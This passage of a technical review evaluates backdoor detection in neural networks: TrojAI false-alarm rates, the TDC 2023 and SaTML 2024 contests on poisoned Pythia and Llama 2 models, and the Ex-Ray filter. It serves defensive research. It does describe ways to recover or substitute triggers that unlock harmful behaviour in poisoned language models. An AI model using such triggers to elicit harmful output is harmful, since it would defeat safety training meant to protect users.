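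For most rounds, the organisers divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set and said which of its models were poisoned. NIST kept the test set on its own servers and ran each team's detector on it without an internet connection. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. The organisers kept the holdout set to check for this.

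Teams still had an advantage that a real buyer would lack. Before each round, the organisers told them what kinds of trigger to expect, how large the triggers might be and where they might appear (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *BEAGLE*). According to NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, a score applies only to the dataset it was measured on and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

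### Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC

A detector gives each model a probability p of being poisoned. TrojAI first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one. Lower scores are better. A detector that gives a clean model a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 to the sum. If it says 0.9 instead, it adds 2.30, and if it says 0.99, it adds 4.61. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.693, and the organisers set the target at half of that, 0.3465. Cheng and colleagues estimate that reaching the target usually takes an accuracy of about 91%.

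Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a detector classifies 90% of models correctly. If it assigns 90% probability to every verdict, it scores 0.325 and meets the target. If it assigns 99%, it scores 0.470 and fails with the same verdicts. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some capped the extreme values. In Round 2, one team's detector scored 6.19, far worse than answering 0.5 for every model, even though it ranked poisoned models above clean ones more often than chance.

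The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main score. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of poisoned models a detector catches against the share of clean models it flags as its cut-off falls. This area equals the chance that the detector gives a poisoned model a higher score than a clean one.

AUC does not depend on any particular cut-off, so it does not give a false-alarm rate. If a detector gave every clean model 0.6 and every poisoned model 0.7, its AUC would be a perfect 1.00, but a cut-off of 0.5 would flag every model. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, AUC can be roughly converted to a false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 that catches 90% of poisoned models then flags about 30% of clean ones. To catch the same share of poisoned models while flagging only 5% of clean ones, it would need an AUC of about 0.98.

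The first round shows how uncertain the scores were. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), four teams beat the target on the test set, but two of them missed it on the 100 holdout models, scoring 0.40 and 0.41. Both scores had a margin of error of about 0.12, so the misses may have been due to chance. NIST concluded that the teams as a group had not tuned their detectors too closely to the test set.

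### Clean models that fooled at least half the teams

Reese and colleagues examined whether some clean models were especially likely to be mistaken for poisoned ones. For Rounds 1 to 12, they took each team's best submission, leaving out those with a poor cross-entropy, and treated any probability above 0.5 as a classification of "poisoned". They then counted the clean models that at least half the teams misclassified. The last column of the table gives the highest AUC they list for trigger inversion in each round.

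| Round | Task | Clean models that fooled at least half the teams | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 7 of 50 (14%) | 0.91 |
| 2 | Images | 2 of 72 (3%) | 0.91 |
| 3 | Images | 11 of 144 (8%) | 0.92 |
| 4 | Images | 6 of 144 (4%) | 0.93 |
| 5 | Review sentiment | 36 of 252 (14%) | 0.95 |
| 6 | Review sentiment | 16 of 240 (7%) | 0.94 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 8 of 192 (4%) | 0.92 |
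| 8 | Answering questions | 7 of 180 (4%) | 0.92 |
| 9 | Text | 22 of 216 (10%) | 0.92 |
| 10 | Object detection | 8 of 72 (11%) | 0.96 |
| 11 | Images | 1 of 108 (1%) | 0.86 |
| 12 | PDF files | 2 of 60 (3%) | Not listed |

These percentages are not the false-alarm rate of any one detector. Suppose five teams each flag 20% of clean models. If their mistakes are independent, only about 6% of clean models will be flagged by three or more teams. If all five flag the same clean models, the figure is 20%.

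The counts set limits on the average false-alarm rate. At least half the teams wrongly flagged each clean model in the third column, and fewer than half flagged each of the other clean models. In Round 5, the average rate must therefore have been between 7% and 57%. In Round 2, it could have been anywhere from 1.4% to 51%, so the low count in that round doesn't show that false alarms were rare.

The counts also do not track AUC. Round 10 had one of the highest shares of widely misjudged clean models and the highest AUC in the table, while Round 11 had the lowest share and the lowest AUC. AUC also falls when detectors miss poisoned models, and these counts exclude such misses.

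### False-alarm rates of single detectors

The best figures for single detectors come from *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), by a Purdue University team that took part in the competition. The team tested several detectors on the public training sets. One was ABS, a trigger-inversion program that uses the behaviour of individual neurons to choose which labels to test. The team also tested ABS with Ex-Ray, its own filter for discarding natural triggers, and a classifier from the research institute SRI that learns from the results of a trigger search. The table covers searches for polygon triggers.

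| Detector | Round | Clean models flagged | Poisoned models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2 | 332 of 552 (60%) | 180 of 252 (71%) |
| SRI classifier | 2 | 17 of 158 (11%) | 120 of 146 (82%) |
| ABS | 2 | 218 of 552 (39%) | 254 of 276 (92%) |
| ABS | 3 | 208 of 504 (41%) | 235 of 252 (93%) |
| ABS | 4 | 355 of 504 (70%) | 137 of 143 (96%) |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 2 | 19 of 552 (3%) | 198 of 276 (72%) |
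| ABS with Ex-Ray | 3 | 46 of 504 (9%) | 200 of 252 (79%) |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 4 | 53 of 504 (11%) | 105 of 143 (73%) |

Liu and colleagues let ABS search for fairly large triggers to give their filter a hard test. This catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones, so the false-alarm rates for ABS alone are higher than a careful user would accept. The planted polygons in Round 2 covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. With a trigger size limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

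The jump in Round 4 has a different cause. The organisers cut the number of clean example pictures from 10–20 to 2–5, which made it easier for a search to find a patch that happened to work on all of them. A patch that fools the model on half the pictures of a class has a one in four chance of fooling it on both of two pictures, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of fooling it on all of ten. Many of the alarms in Round 4 may therefore have come from patches that would have failed on new pictures, and so were not triggers.

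These rates explain how only 2 of 72 clean models in Round 2 were misclassified by at least half the teams, while ABS flagged 39%. The two figures come from different sets of models. The first also uses each team's best submission, and Purdue's best submission combined ABS with Ex-Ray. Different detectors may also have flagged different clean models.

### Looking for what the misjudged models had in common

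The organisers had recorded how they trained every model, so Reese and colleagues could check whether the widely misjudged clean models had anything in common. They left out Rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few such models. For the other rounds, they used a permutation test, which compares a group with random groups of the same size. They tested one recorded property at a time, such as the strength of the adversarial training.

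1. Take the property's values for the misjudged models, such as the six in Round 4.
2. Draw 10,000 random groups of six from all the clean models in the round.
3. Measure how far the misjudged group's values are from those of each random group, and take the average.
4. Do the same for every random group, comparing it with the other random groups.
5. Call the property significant if the misjudged group's average distance is greater than that of 95% of the random groups.

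For numerical variables, the distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 20% of one group and 70% of the other had a training strength of 4 or less, and no other value gave a wider gap, the distance would be 0.5. For categorical variables, such as the source of the training data, it is the largest difference between the two groups in any category's share.

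In Round 4, only the strength of the adversarial training was significant, and the misjudged models most often had the highest setting. In Round 5, the method and strength of the adversarial training were both significant, and so was the source of the training data. Half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food, one of 11 collections the organisers used. If the collections were about equally common, only three or four of the 36 would be expected to come from any one of them. Reese and colleagues found a similar bias towards one dataset in Rounds 6 and 9.

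Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same settings caused no false alarms. Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so a round with 15 unrelated properties would produce at least one significant result about half the time. This is a particular concern in Round 4, where only one property was significant. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the grocery reviews.

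The reviews might have taught the classifiers strong natural triggers, since food reviews could contain a few words that appear almost entirely with one label. But Reese and colleagues point out that the collection may be so distinctive that detectors trained on other models did badly on it. They did not search the misjudged models for natural triggers. Running the same trigger search on the grocery models and on other clean models from Round 5 would help to separate the two explanations.

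The result for adversarial training is surprising, because the organisers had introduced it to prevent false alarms. It may reduce false alarms overall but still cause some when it is very strong. Strong adversarial training tends to make a model less accurate, and a detector can misclassify ordinary errors as the effect of a trigger. It also changes the model's weights, which could cause false alarms in a detector trained on few such models. Both explanations are guesses, and the permutation test cannot distinguish between them.

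### Whether natural triggers distorted the results

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's metrics, because the natural triggers they found in clean models in their Round 11 patch experiments were weaker than the planted ones. They therefore think the competition's division into clean and poisoned models still holds.

Liu and colleagues at Purdue give a different account of Round 2. They write that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones, and that these caused many false alarms. In one clean model, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS found a small patch, similar to the second sign's symbol, that made the model mistake the first sign for the second. ABS and Neural Cleanse both classified the model as poisoned.

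The 40% seems to refer to the 218 models that ABS flagged at one setting, so it is better read as a false-alarm rate than as a count of natural triggers. Some of the patches may also fail the requirement that a person's judgement stay the same, since someone who sees the second sign's symbol on a blue octagon might reasonably read it as the second sign.

Even so, there is good evidence that features distinguishing the two classes caused many of the false alarms. Ex-Ray discards a trigger if it relies on those features. In Round 2, it removed 91% of ABS's false alarms for polygon triggers but only 22% of its correct detections. If the false alarms had been unrelated to the differences between classes, Ex-Ray should not have separated them from correct detections so well.

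In *Round 3 is Now Live!*, Kulp-McDowall (2020) told teams that the competition was moving to Round 3 partly because of "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data". Round 3 used the same kinds of models with adversarial training added. When ABS searched for triggers of the same size in both rounds, Liu and colleagues found fewer false alarms in Round 3, although there were still many.

*DECK* (2022) describes a more direct test. In Round 4, the leading team's detector still flagged 14 clean models. The researchers retrained these models to resist changes that affect the whole picture, which lowered their accuracy by 0.10% on average. The same detector then flagged none of them and caught as many poisoned models as before. This suggests that a natural weakness had caused the false alarms. But any retraining might have changed the scores of models close to the cut-off, and the researchers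 do not report a comparison with ordinary retraining of the same models.

A buyer could not use this method to show that a suspicious model was never backdoored, because the retraining also removes planted backdoors. *DECK* instead proposes that honest developers apply it to their models before publishing them, so that poisoned models stand out.

Natural triggers also seem to have affected the scores. On the hidden test set for Round 2, ABS alone had an AUC of 0.736, while a tuned version with Ex-Ray reached 0.892 and took first place. Some of that gain may have come from the tuning. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), also from Purdue, reports a similar gain on the Round 2 training models, where adding a check for natural features raised its detector's AUC from 0.76 to 0.89.

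The two accounts concern different rounds, so they conflict less than they seem to. Round 11 used adversarial training and had only one clean model that was widely misjudged, so experiments on it provide little evidence about Round 2. Reese and colleagues themselves call false positives a major issue throughout the programme, though they attribute many of them to ordinary classification errors.

A model with a natural trigger is still correctly labelled "clean", because nobody planted anything in it, so the organisers can fairly count an alarm as the detector's mistake. But a team with a good filter for natural triggers will then rank above a team that finds planted triggers equally well but lacks such a filter. That ranking is right for someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model, but it may not be right for someone who wants to know whether an attacker could exploit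 it.

### Language models

The best results came in the rounds on reinforcement learning and language models. SRI's detector reached an AUC of 1.00 in both lava-grid rounds that Reese and colleagues list. Four teams also reached 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024, including Purdue with BAIT, which looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger.

That round had only 24 language models, 12 for training and 12 for testing. If half of the test models were clean, a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking every backdoored model above every clean one, so the result is unlikely to be luck. It is still weak evidence about false alarms, because a detector that flagged 39% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

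The planted behaviour was also unusually easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply, and the models had learned these so thoroughly that they could often produce the rest from the first word. Given "mercury", for example, a model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". The organisers later changed their method so that the trigger altered the content of the reply, as with the advertisements, without fixing its wording.

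Reese and colleagues also tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models that the organisers had left out because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell almost to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, a similar change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so weak triggers do not always defeat detectors. The perfect scores apply to a few models with one kind of strong backdoor and don't show how a detector would perform on the many fine-tuned chat models that companies publish.

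### What false alarms mean when backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned. The share is presumably much smaller in a public collection, so an alarm there is more likely to be false. Suppose a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones, and a tester runs it on 100,000 models.

| | Half the models are poisoned | One in 1,000 is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged | 45,000 of 50,000 | 90 of 100 |
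| Clean models flagged | 2,500 of 50,000 | 4,995 of 99,900 |
| Share of flagged models that are poisoned | 94.7% | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many clean models that the small share it wrongly flags far outnumbers the poisoned ones. The example is also optimistic. A false-alarm rate of 5% at that level of detection corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98 under the earlier assumption, which none of the detectors listed for Rounds 1 to 11 reached.

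For half of the flagged models to be poisoned, the detector could flag only about 0.09% of clean ones, or one in 1,100. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, a tester would need to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The largest hidden test set in the first 12 rounds had 252 clean models. A detector that raised no false alarms on those could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%.

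Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if its errors differed from the first's. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, 81 poisoned models and about 250 clean ones would remain, so about 24% of those flagged twice would be poisoned. TrojAI's results suggest that errors are partly independent. In Round 3, Reese and colleagues combined 17 detectors from three teams and reached a cross-entropy of 0.148. Combinations of a single team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23.

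Some clean models are misclassified as backdoored by most detectors, including one in seven of the clean models in Round 5. A second detector will often make the same mistake as the first on such a model, so the tester has to examine the trigger that the search found.

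## Unintended triggers in competitions to recover planted ones

When a search finds a string that sets off a backdoor, that string may not be the one the attacker planted. In two contests on generative language models, every model was poisoned and entrants had to recover the planted triggers. The organisers knew all of those triggers, so they could identify unintended triggers, which are strings that set off a planted behaviour but were not used to plant it.

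### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

The first contest, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functions in language models. The organisers took two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to submit 20 guesses at the triggers for each of the other 80.

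*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), by the team that won the contest on the smaller model, gives an example of an unintended trigger. The sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model write a malicious Linux command. The trigger was the whole prompt and the target was one fixed text. The contest did not test whether triggers work when added to many different inputs, as most triggers discussed so far do.

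The organisers scored entrants on two things, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define. Both rely on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Recall measures how closely the guesses resemble the planted triggers. For one target it is

Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y), summed over the planted triggers y in Y,

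where Y is the set of ten planted triggers and the maximum is over the submitted guesses x. Each planted trigger is therefore compared with the guess most like it. The other score measures forcing success. The model continues from each guess, always choosing its likeliest next token, and the score is the average BLEU between its output and the target.

| Search method | Recall | Forcing success |
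|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team forced the target output almost every time. Straznickas and colleagues measured 100% on their own computers and attribute the small shortfall to rounding errors that changed with the number of prompts they ran at once. But the team's recall of 0.167 is no better than guesswork, since Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 because some of their words would match the planted triggers by chance.

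A recall score of 0.167 leaves little room for exact recovery of planted triggers. If an entrant had found one of the ten planted triggers exactly and scored 0.14 on each of the other nine, recall would have been (1 + 9 × 0.14)/10, or about 0.23. No entrant scored above 0.17, and Straznickas and colleagues say that nobody identified the planted triggers. Yet a full entry contained 1,600 strings, twice the number of planted triggers, and nearly all of the winners' strings worked. Unintended triggers were therefore plentiful in these models, and a search was far more likely to find one of them than a planted trigger.

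The standard version of GCG, which swaps tokens in much the same way as the search by Wallace and colleagues, scored only 0.068 in the same table. The winners tuned its settings and made the search concentrate on whichever token of the target the model was least likely to produce, since one wrong token can derail everything after it. The average time to force a target fell from 120 seconds to 17. A tester who had tried only the standard version might have concluded that these models had few working triggers.

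### How tightly the triggers were planted

A search of this kind looks for the string that makes the target most probable. If the planted trigger were the best string in its neighbourhood, a search that started there would find nothing better. When Straznickas and colleagues started searches from the planted triggers, they found a better string for all but about 33% of them in the final version of the smaller model, and for all but 5.5% in an earlier version that the organisers had released for the development phase.

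They also measured the loss on the target, which is minus the logarithm of the target's probability. After 50 steps, it had fallen by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model. If a planted trigger gave its target a probability of 37%, a 30% fall in the loss would raise that to 50%, and a 70% fall to 74%.

Straznickas and colleagues call this property the tightness of the planting. In a loosely planted model, a better search does not make recovery easier, because the planted trigger is not what the search optimises for. Even tight planting would not be enough to ensure recovery. The 33% of triggers that survived the test were better than the nearby strings the search tried, but a search that starts elsewhere can stop at an unrelated string that works just as well. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives to single out the planted triggers, but none worked.

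The final models were probably tighter because the organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers harder to find. Forcing a target from a random starting point also took more work in those models. An attacker could use the same kind of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss a trigger if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to similar strings. A loosely planted trigger is easier to detect because many strings reveal the behaviour, but a tester will seldom find the one the attacker used.

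### From one planted trigger to another

Straznickas and colleagues were surprised to find that they could search for a string for one target much faster by starting from a known trigger for a completely different target than from random tokens or ordinary text. The search sometimes took only one to three steps. They suggest that planting the triggers may have created some internal structure that connects them, but they did not investigate further.

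Another entrant, Suri, describes a related effect in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. While Suri was searching for a string that would produce a particular sentence about human behaviour, the model began to write other planted targets, including a command that formats a disk. Suri then started each search from known triggers, which raised the entry's overall score from around 20 to around 30. Adding each newly found string to the pool of starting points helped to raise it to 56. Recall stayed low throughout. Near the end, Suri kept the search running after it had succeeded and submitted the strings that made the target most probable, but recall rose only from about 13 to 16, still within the range that random sentences score.

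Both observations suggest that planting the triggers made the targets easier to produce in general. An ordinary language model would not be expected to answer a jumble of tokens with a disk-formatting command. After fine-tuning on 1,000 strange prompts, each paired with one of 100 texts, the model may have learned to answer strange prompts in general with one of those texts. If so, many of the unintended triggers are a side effect of the planting, and a clean model would not have them.

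### The 2024 contest on Llama 2

The second contest took place at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, and its triggers were closer to the usual kind. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe poisoning five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, while training them to refuse harmful requests. The models learned from people's choices between two answers. For each model, the organisers added a secret string to a quarter of the training prompts and marked the harmful answer to those prompts as the better one. Each model then behaved safely unless a request ended with its string.

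Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The string could not contain instructions of its own, and it had to work on questions in general, so the organisers added it to all 2,300 questions in a private test set. A separate model, trained on unpoisoned data, then gave each answer a reward, which was lower for more harmful answers. The table gives average rewards. The column for random strings comes from a smaller set of questions.

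| Planted trigger | No string | Random strings | Best string submitted | Planted trigger's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −12.0 |
| A run of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.0 | −7.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | 0.8 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.3 | −7.5 |

Two submissions beat a planted trigger in Rando and colleagues' results, although they write that only one did. Both were for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, whose planted trigger was the weakest of the five and scored −5.18. The winning team, TML, reached −7.09 with a long jumble of word fragments that shared no tokens with the planted trigger. Another team reached −6.02.

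For three of the other models, the best string approximated the planted trigger. TML's string for the "SpyL4bb" model contained "L4bb", and its string for the second model contained the same run of punctuation as the trigger. A student, Krystof Mitka, submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the trigger's exclamation mark, and recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The partial matches show that a model responds to parts of its trigger, which is a much weaker finding than a trigger unrelated to the planted one.

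Strings with no visible connection to the planted trigger varied widely in effect between models. In the "CalatheaOrnata" model, several scored around −6, a large change from 2.7 but only half the effect of the planted trigger. In the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, the strongest scored −1.2. Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on how badly a model can be made to behave. That holds for four of their models but not the fifth, so it is only a tendency. The 12 teams also had limited computing power and may not have found the strongest strings in the other four.

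### What separated the successful methods

The two leading teams compared the five models. All five came from the same original model, and training on a poisoned dataset had changed the embeddings of the tokens in each secret string more than those of other tokens. For each model, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in each of the other models, and kept only the tokens that appeared on every list. This cut a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth, "CalatheaOrnata". TML then tried random combinations of five tokens and kept those that lowered the reward.

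Mitka ranked tokens in a similar way and added some guesswork. For the last model, only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so he tried "Global" and "ing" as the missing pieces.

For two of the models, which tended to refuse unsafe requests in nearly the same words each time, TML also used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. This second method produced the string that beat "ILoveAppleJuice". The comparison of embeddings led towards planted triggers because it was based on traces of the poisoning, while the second method targeted only the effect and produced a string unrelated to the planted triggers.

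The third-placed team searched each model using gradients and random recombination, without comparing the models' embeddings. It scored −20.4 in total over the five models, against −33.4 for TML, −29.7 for Mitka and −37.7 for the planted triggers. Comparing embeddings was therefore a large advantage, but a buyer with only one suspicious model could not do it. Rando and colleagues make the same point about their own contest.

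Entrants in the 2023 challenge could also compare their models with the original Pythia, but they still recovered none of the planted triggers. Several differences could explain this. Each Llama model had one trigger, planted using a quarter of the training data, whereas each Pythia model had 1,000 triggers made mostly of ordinary words. Straznickas and colleagues also say that the organisers' adversarial training stopped them from working out what had changed inside the models.

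In a follow-up study, *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the planted strings in the SaTML models behave differently from the entrants' strings. They altered each string slightly, for example by changing capital letters or adding a phrase such as "Be concise", and measured how much the reward changed. In all five models, the planted trigger's reward changed by a smaller percentage than the average for the other strings. With added phrases, the planted trigger's reward changed by 7% in the first model, compared with an average of 136% for the other strings. In the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the figures were 73% and 141%. Ranking strings by this measure separated planted from unplanted ones with an AUC of 0.90 for added phrases and 0.84 for small character changes.

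Part of that separation may come from measuring changes as percentages. A change of one point is 8% of a reward of −12 but 25% of a reward of −4, so a strong string looks more stable than a weak one. The planted trigger was the strongest string in four of the five models. A fairer test would compare strings with similar rewards. The AUC is also very uncertain because the sample has only five planted triggers.

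### Alternative triggers in poisoned image classifiers

Researchers had found unintended triggers in image models some years earlier. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020), the attacker has a poisoned classifier but knows neither its trigger nor its training data. The attacker's method has four steps.

1. Put a program that removes noise in front of the classifier, and take the majority answer over many noisy copies of each picture. The combination is harder to fool than the classifier alone.
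2. Alter some pictures until this sturdier combination misclassifies them. The changes have to be large, and in a poisoned model they often contain blotches of a distinctive colour.
3. Have a person pick out a blotch, then either crop it or make a plain patch of the same colour.
4. Paste the patch onto new pictures and test it on the original classifier.

Sun and colleagues poisoned six classifiers using three methods. In each one, their patch had a higher success rate than the planted trigger, by 4 to 17 percentage points. The widest gap was 89.2% against 72.6%, in a model with five classes. Some of the patches had the same colours as the planted trigger but a different pattern. When the planted trigger was black and white, the patches that worked were noisy and looked nothing like it. The comparison favours the patches a little, since 89.2% is the best result from several patches and the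 planted triggers were weak by the standards of later work.

Unlike the two language-model contests, this study included clean models. Fifteen volunteers with some knowledge of machine learning examined clean and poisoned classifiers from TrojAI's practice round. The five who used the full method made patches that succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones, so planting one trigger in these classifiers had created others. But the control shows only that this method finds little in clean models. Tao and colleagues found their strong patch for a clean ImageNet classifier by optimising every pixel, whereas the volunteers chose a blotch by eye.

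*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 image contest in which the best entrants separated clean from poisoned classifiers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, and named the attacker's target label for 98.6% of poisoned models. But the best score for marking the planted patch's location and shape was 28.4%. That score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover, so two squares of the same size would reach it if 44% of each overlapped. The contest did not test whether the predicted patches worked as triggers, so its results do not show how many of the misses were unintended triggers and how many were plain errors.

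Language models also respond to substitute triggers that were not found by searching. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the trigger words in several backdoored chat models with different words chosen by hand, and these also produced harmful answers. Moving the trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference. People other than the attacker may therefore be able to use a planted backdoor without knowing its exact trigger.

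### What carries over to clean models

The competitions show that a string can reliably force a suspicious output without being a planted trigger. Finding such a string through trigger inversion is therefore poor evidence about what an attacker did, even in a model known to be poisoned. These results do not show how many such strings a clean model has, because planting the backdoors may have created most of those in the competition models.

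A control run on the original Pythia models would help to settle this. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had the weights, but neither Straznickas and colleagues nor Maloyan and colleagues report searching the originals for the same 80 targets. If the winners' search made the original model produce those targets as easily as the poisoned one did, within the same limits on length and computing time, the planting would not be the cause of the unintended triggers. If the search usually failed, the planting would be the likely cause. Searching the poisoned model for similar commands that nobody had planted would be a useful second control. The SaTML organisers did not report results for an unpoisoned copy of their chat model either.

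The nearest substitute is a study of memorisation. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GCG to search for the shortest prompt that makes an ordinary model produce a given text exactly. It counts the text as memorised if that prompt has fewer tokens than the text. Famous quotations often met this test. In one case, adding two tokens to a request for a famous quote made Llama 2 recite a particular saying about imperfection. For texts published after the model's training, the search found no prompt shorter than the text.

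Fine-tuning on a planted target exposes the model to it many times, so the target should behave like the quotations and need only a short prompt. In the original Pythia, a target that was absent from the training data should need a prompt at least as long as itself. If so, a clean model would have unintended triggers for the same targets, but they would be longer and harder to find. However, some of the targets are ordinary Linux commands, which may appear in Pythia's original training data. Publishing the lengths of the winning strings and their targets would allow a first check of this reasoning without new searches.

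The other half of the 2023 challenge offers some evidence about triggers for harmful behaviour rather than a fixed text. Entrants had to make Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which had no planted triggers, carry out 50 kinds of harmful request. Straznickas and colleagues found that searches combined with handwritten tricks worked well, but when they forced the model to begin by agreeing to help, it often still refused. Their prompts were also tailored to particular requests, whereas a SaTML string had to work on every question. A clean chat model may have a single string that works on every question, but neither contest tested for one.

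## Ways to tell a natural trigger from a planted one

A tester who finds a working trigger does not know whether anyone planted it. Researchers have looked for clues in the features the trigger relies on, how confidently the model responds, and the version of the model from before fine-tuning.

### Ex-Ray and the difference between two classes

Ex-Ray, the filter that the Purdue team used in the TrojAI competition, works on image classifiers. It runs after a detector such as ABS has found a trigger that makes the model mistake class A for class B. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, whose faces differ only in the nose. Putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex turns it into a picture of Brian, and the opposite swap works too. A patch that makes a model mistake Alex for Brian is probably natural if it acts on the same features as the nose, and more likely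 to be planted if it acts on other features.

A nose can be anywhere in a picture, so Liu and colleagues make the swap inside the model, at a late layer. Let g(x) be the activations of picture x at that layer and h the rest of the model. A mask M gives each neuron a value from 0 (keep its activation) to 1 (exchange it). For a picture a of class A and a picture b of class B, the mask must satisfy two conditions:

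h(M · g(b) + (1 − M) · g(a)) = B

h(M · g(a) + (1 − M) · g(b)) = A

Ex-Ray then works as follows.

1. Pair clean pictures of A and B at random. Start with a mask that exchanges every neuron, which must work, and shrink it as far as possible while both conditions still hold. The result, M₁, marks the features that separate the two classes.
2. Do the same with pictures of A and copies of those pictures that carry the suspected trigger. The result, M₂, marks the features that the trigger changes.
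3. Add up the smaller of the two masks' values at each neuron. Call the trigger natural if this overlap exceeds a fixed share of the smaller mask's total.
4. If the overlap is too small, test whether each mask can do the other's job. Call the trigger natural if the exchanges still give the intended class more than 80% of the time.
5. Call the model clean if every trigger that the detector found is natural.

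An invented example with five neurons shows how the overlap works.

| | Values at the five neurons | Total | Overlap with M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the classes (M₁) | 1.0, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0 | 2.0 | |
| Trigger P | 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0, 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 (80%) |
| Trigger Q | 0, 0.2, 1.0, 0, 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 (10%) |

With a cut-off of 50%, Ex-Ray would classify P as natural and would treat Q as planted unless Q passed the check in step 4.

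The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by weakening the features of A without adding any features of B. When Liu and colleagues required only the change from A to B, Ex-Ray flagged 157 of the 276 models with planted polygons in Round 2. The full method flagged 198, and both versions had 19 false alarms.

### How much Ex-Ray helps

Liu and colleagues report that Ex-Ray raised accuracy by 17–41 percentage points for ABS, 25 for Neural Cleanse, and 2–15 for two detectors from SRI. These gains look larger than they are, because most of the tests contained at least twice as many clean models as poisoned ones. In those tests, a program that called every model clean would have been right at least two-thirds of the time.

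| Detector and round | Accuracy alone | With Ex-Ray | Calling every model clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, Round 2 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| ABS, Round 4 | 44.2% | 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Neural Cleanse, Round 2 | 48.3% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| SRI trigger search, Round 2 | 53.6% | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| SRI classifier, Round 2 | 85.8% | 88.2% | 52.0% |

(For Neural Cleanse and the SRI trigger search, the paper lists 252 poisoned models, but its accuracy figures only work out with 276.)

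With Ex-Ray, the SRI trigger search did barely better than a program that labels every model clean. Ex-Ray's benefit for ABS is more convincing. If clean and poisoned models count equally, ABS's accuracy in Round 4 rises from 63% to 81%. The same calculation for Neural Cleanse gives a rise from 53% to 66%.

### Planted triggers that look natural

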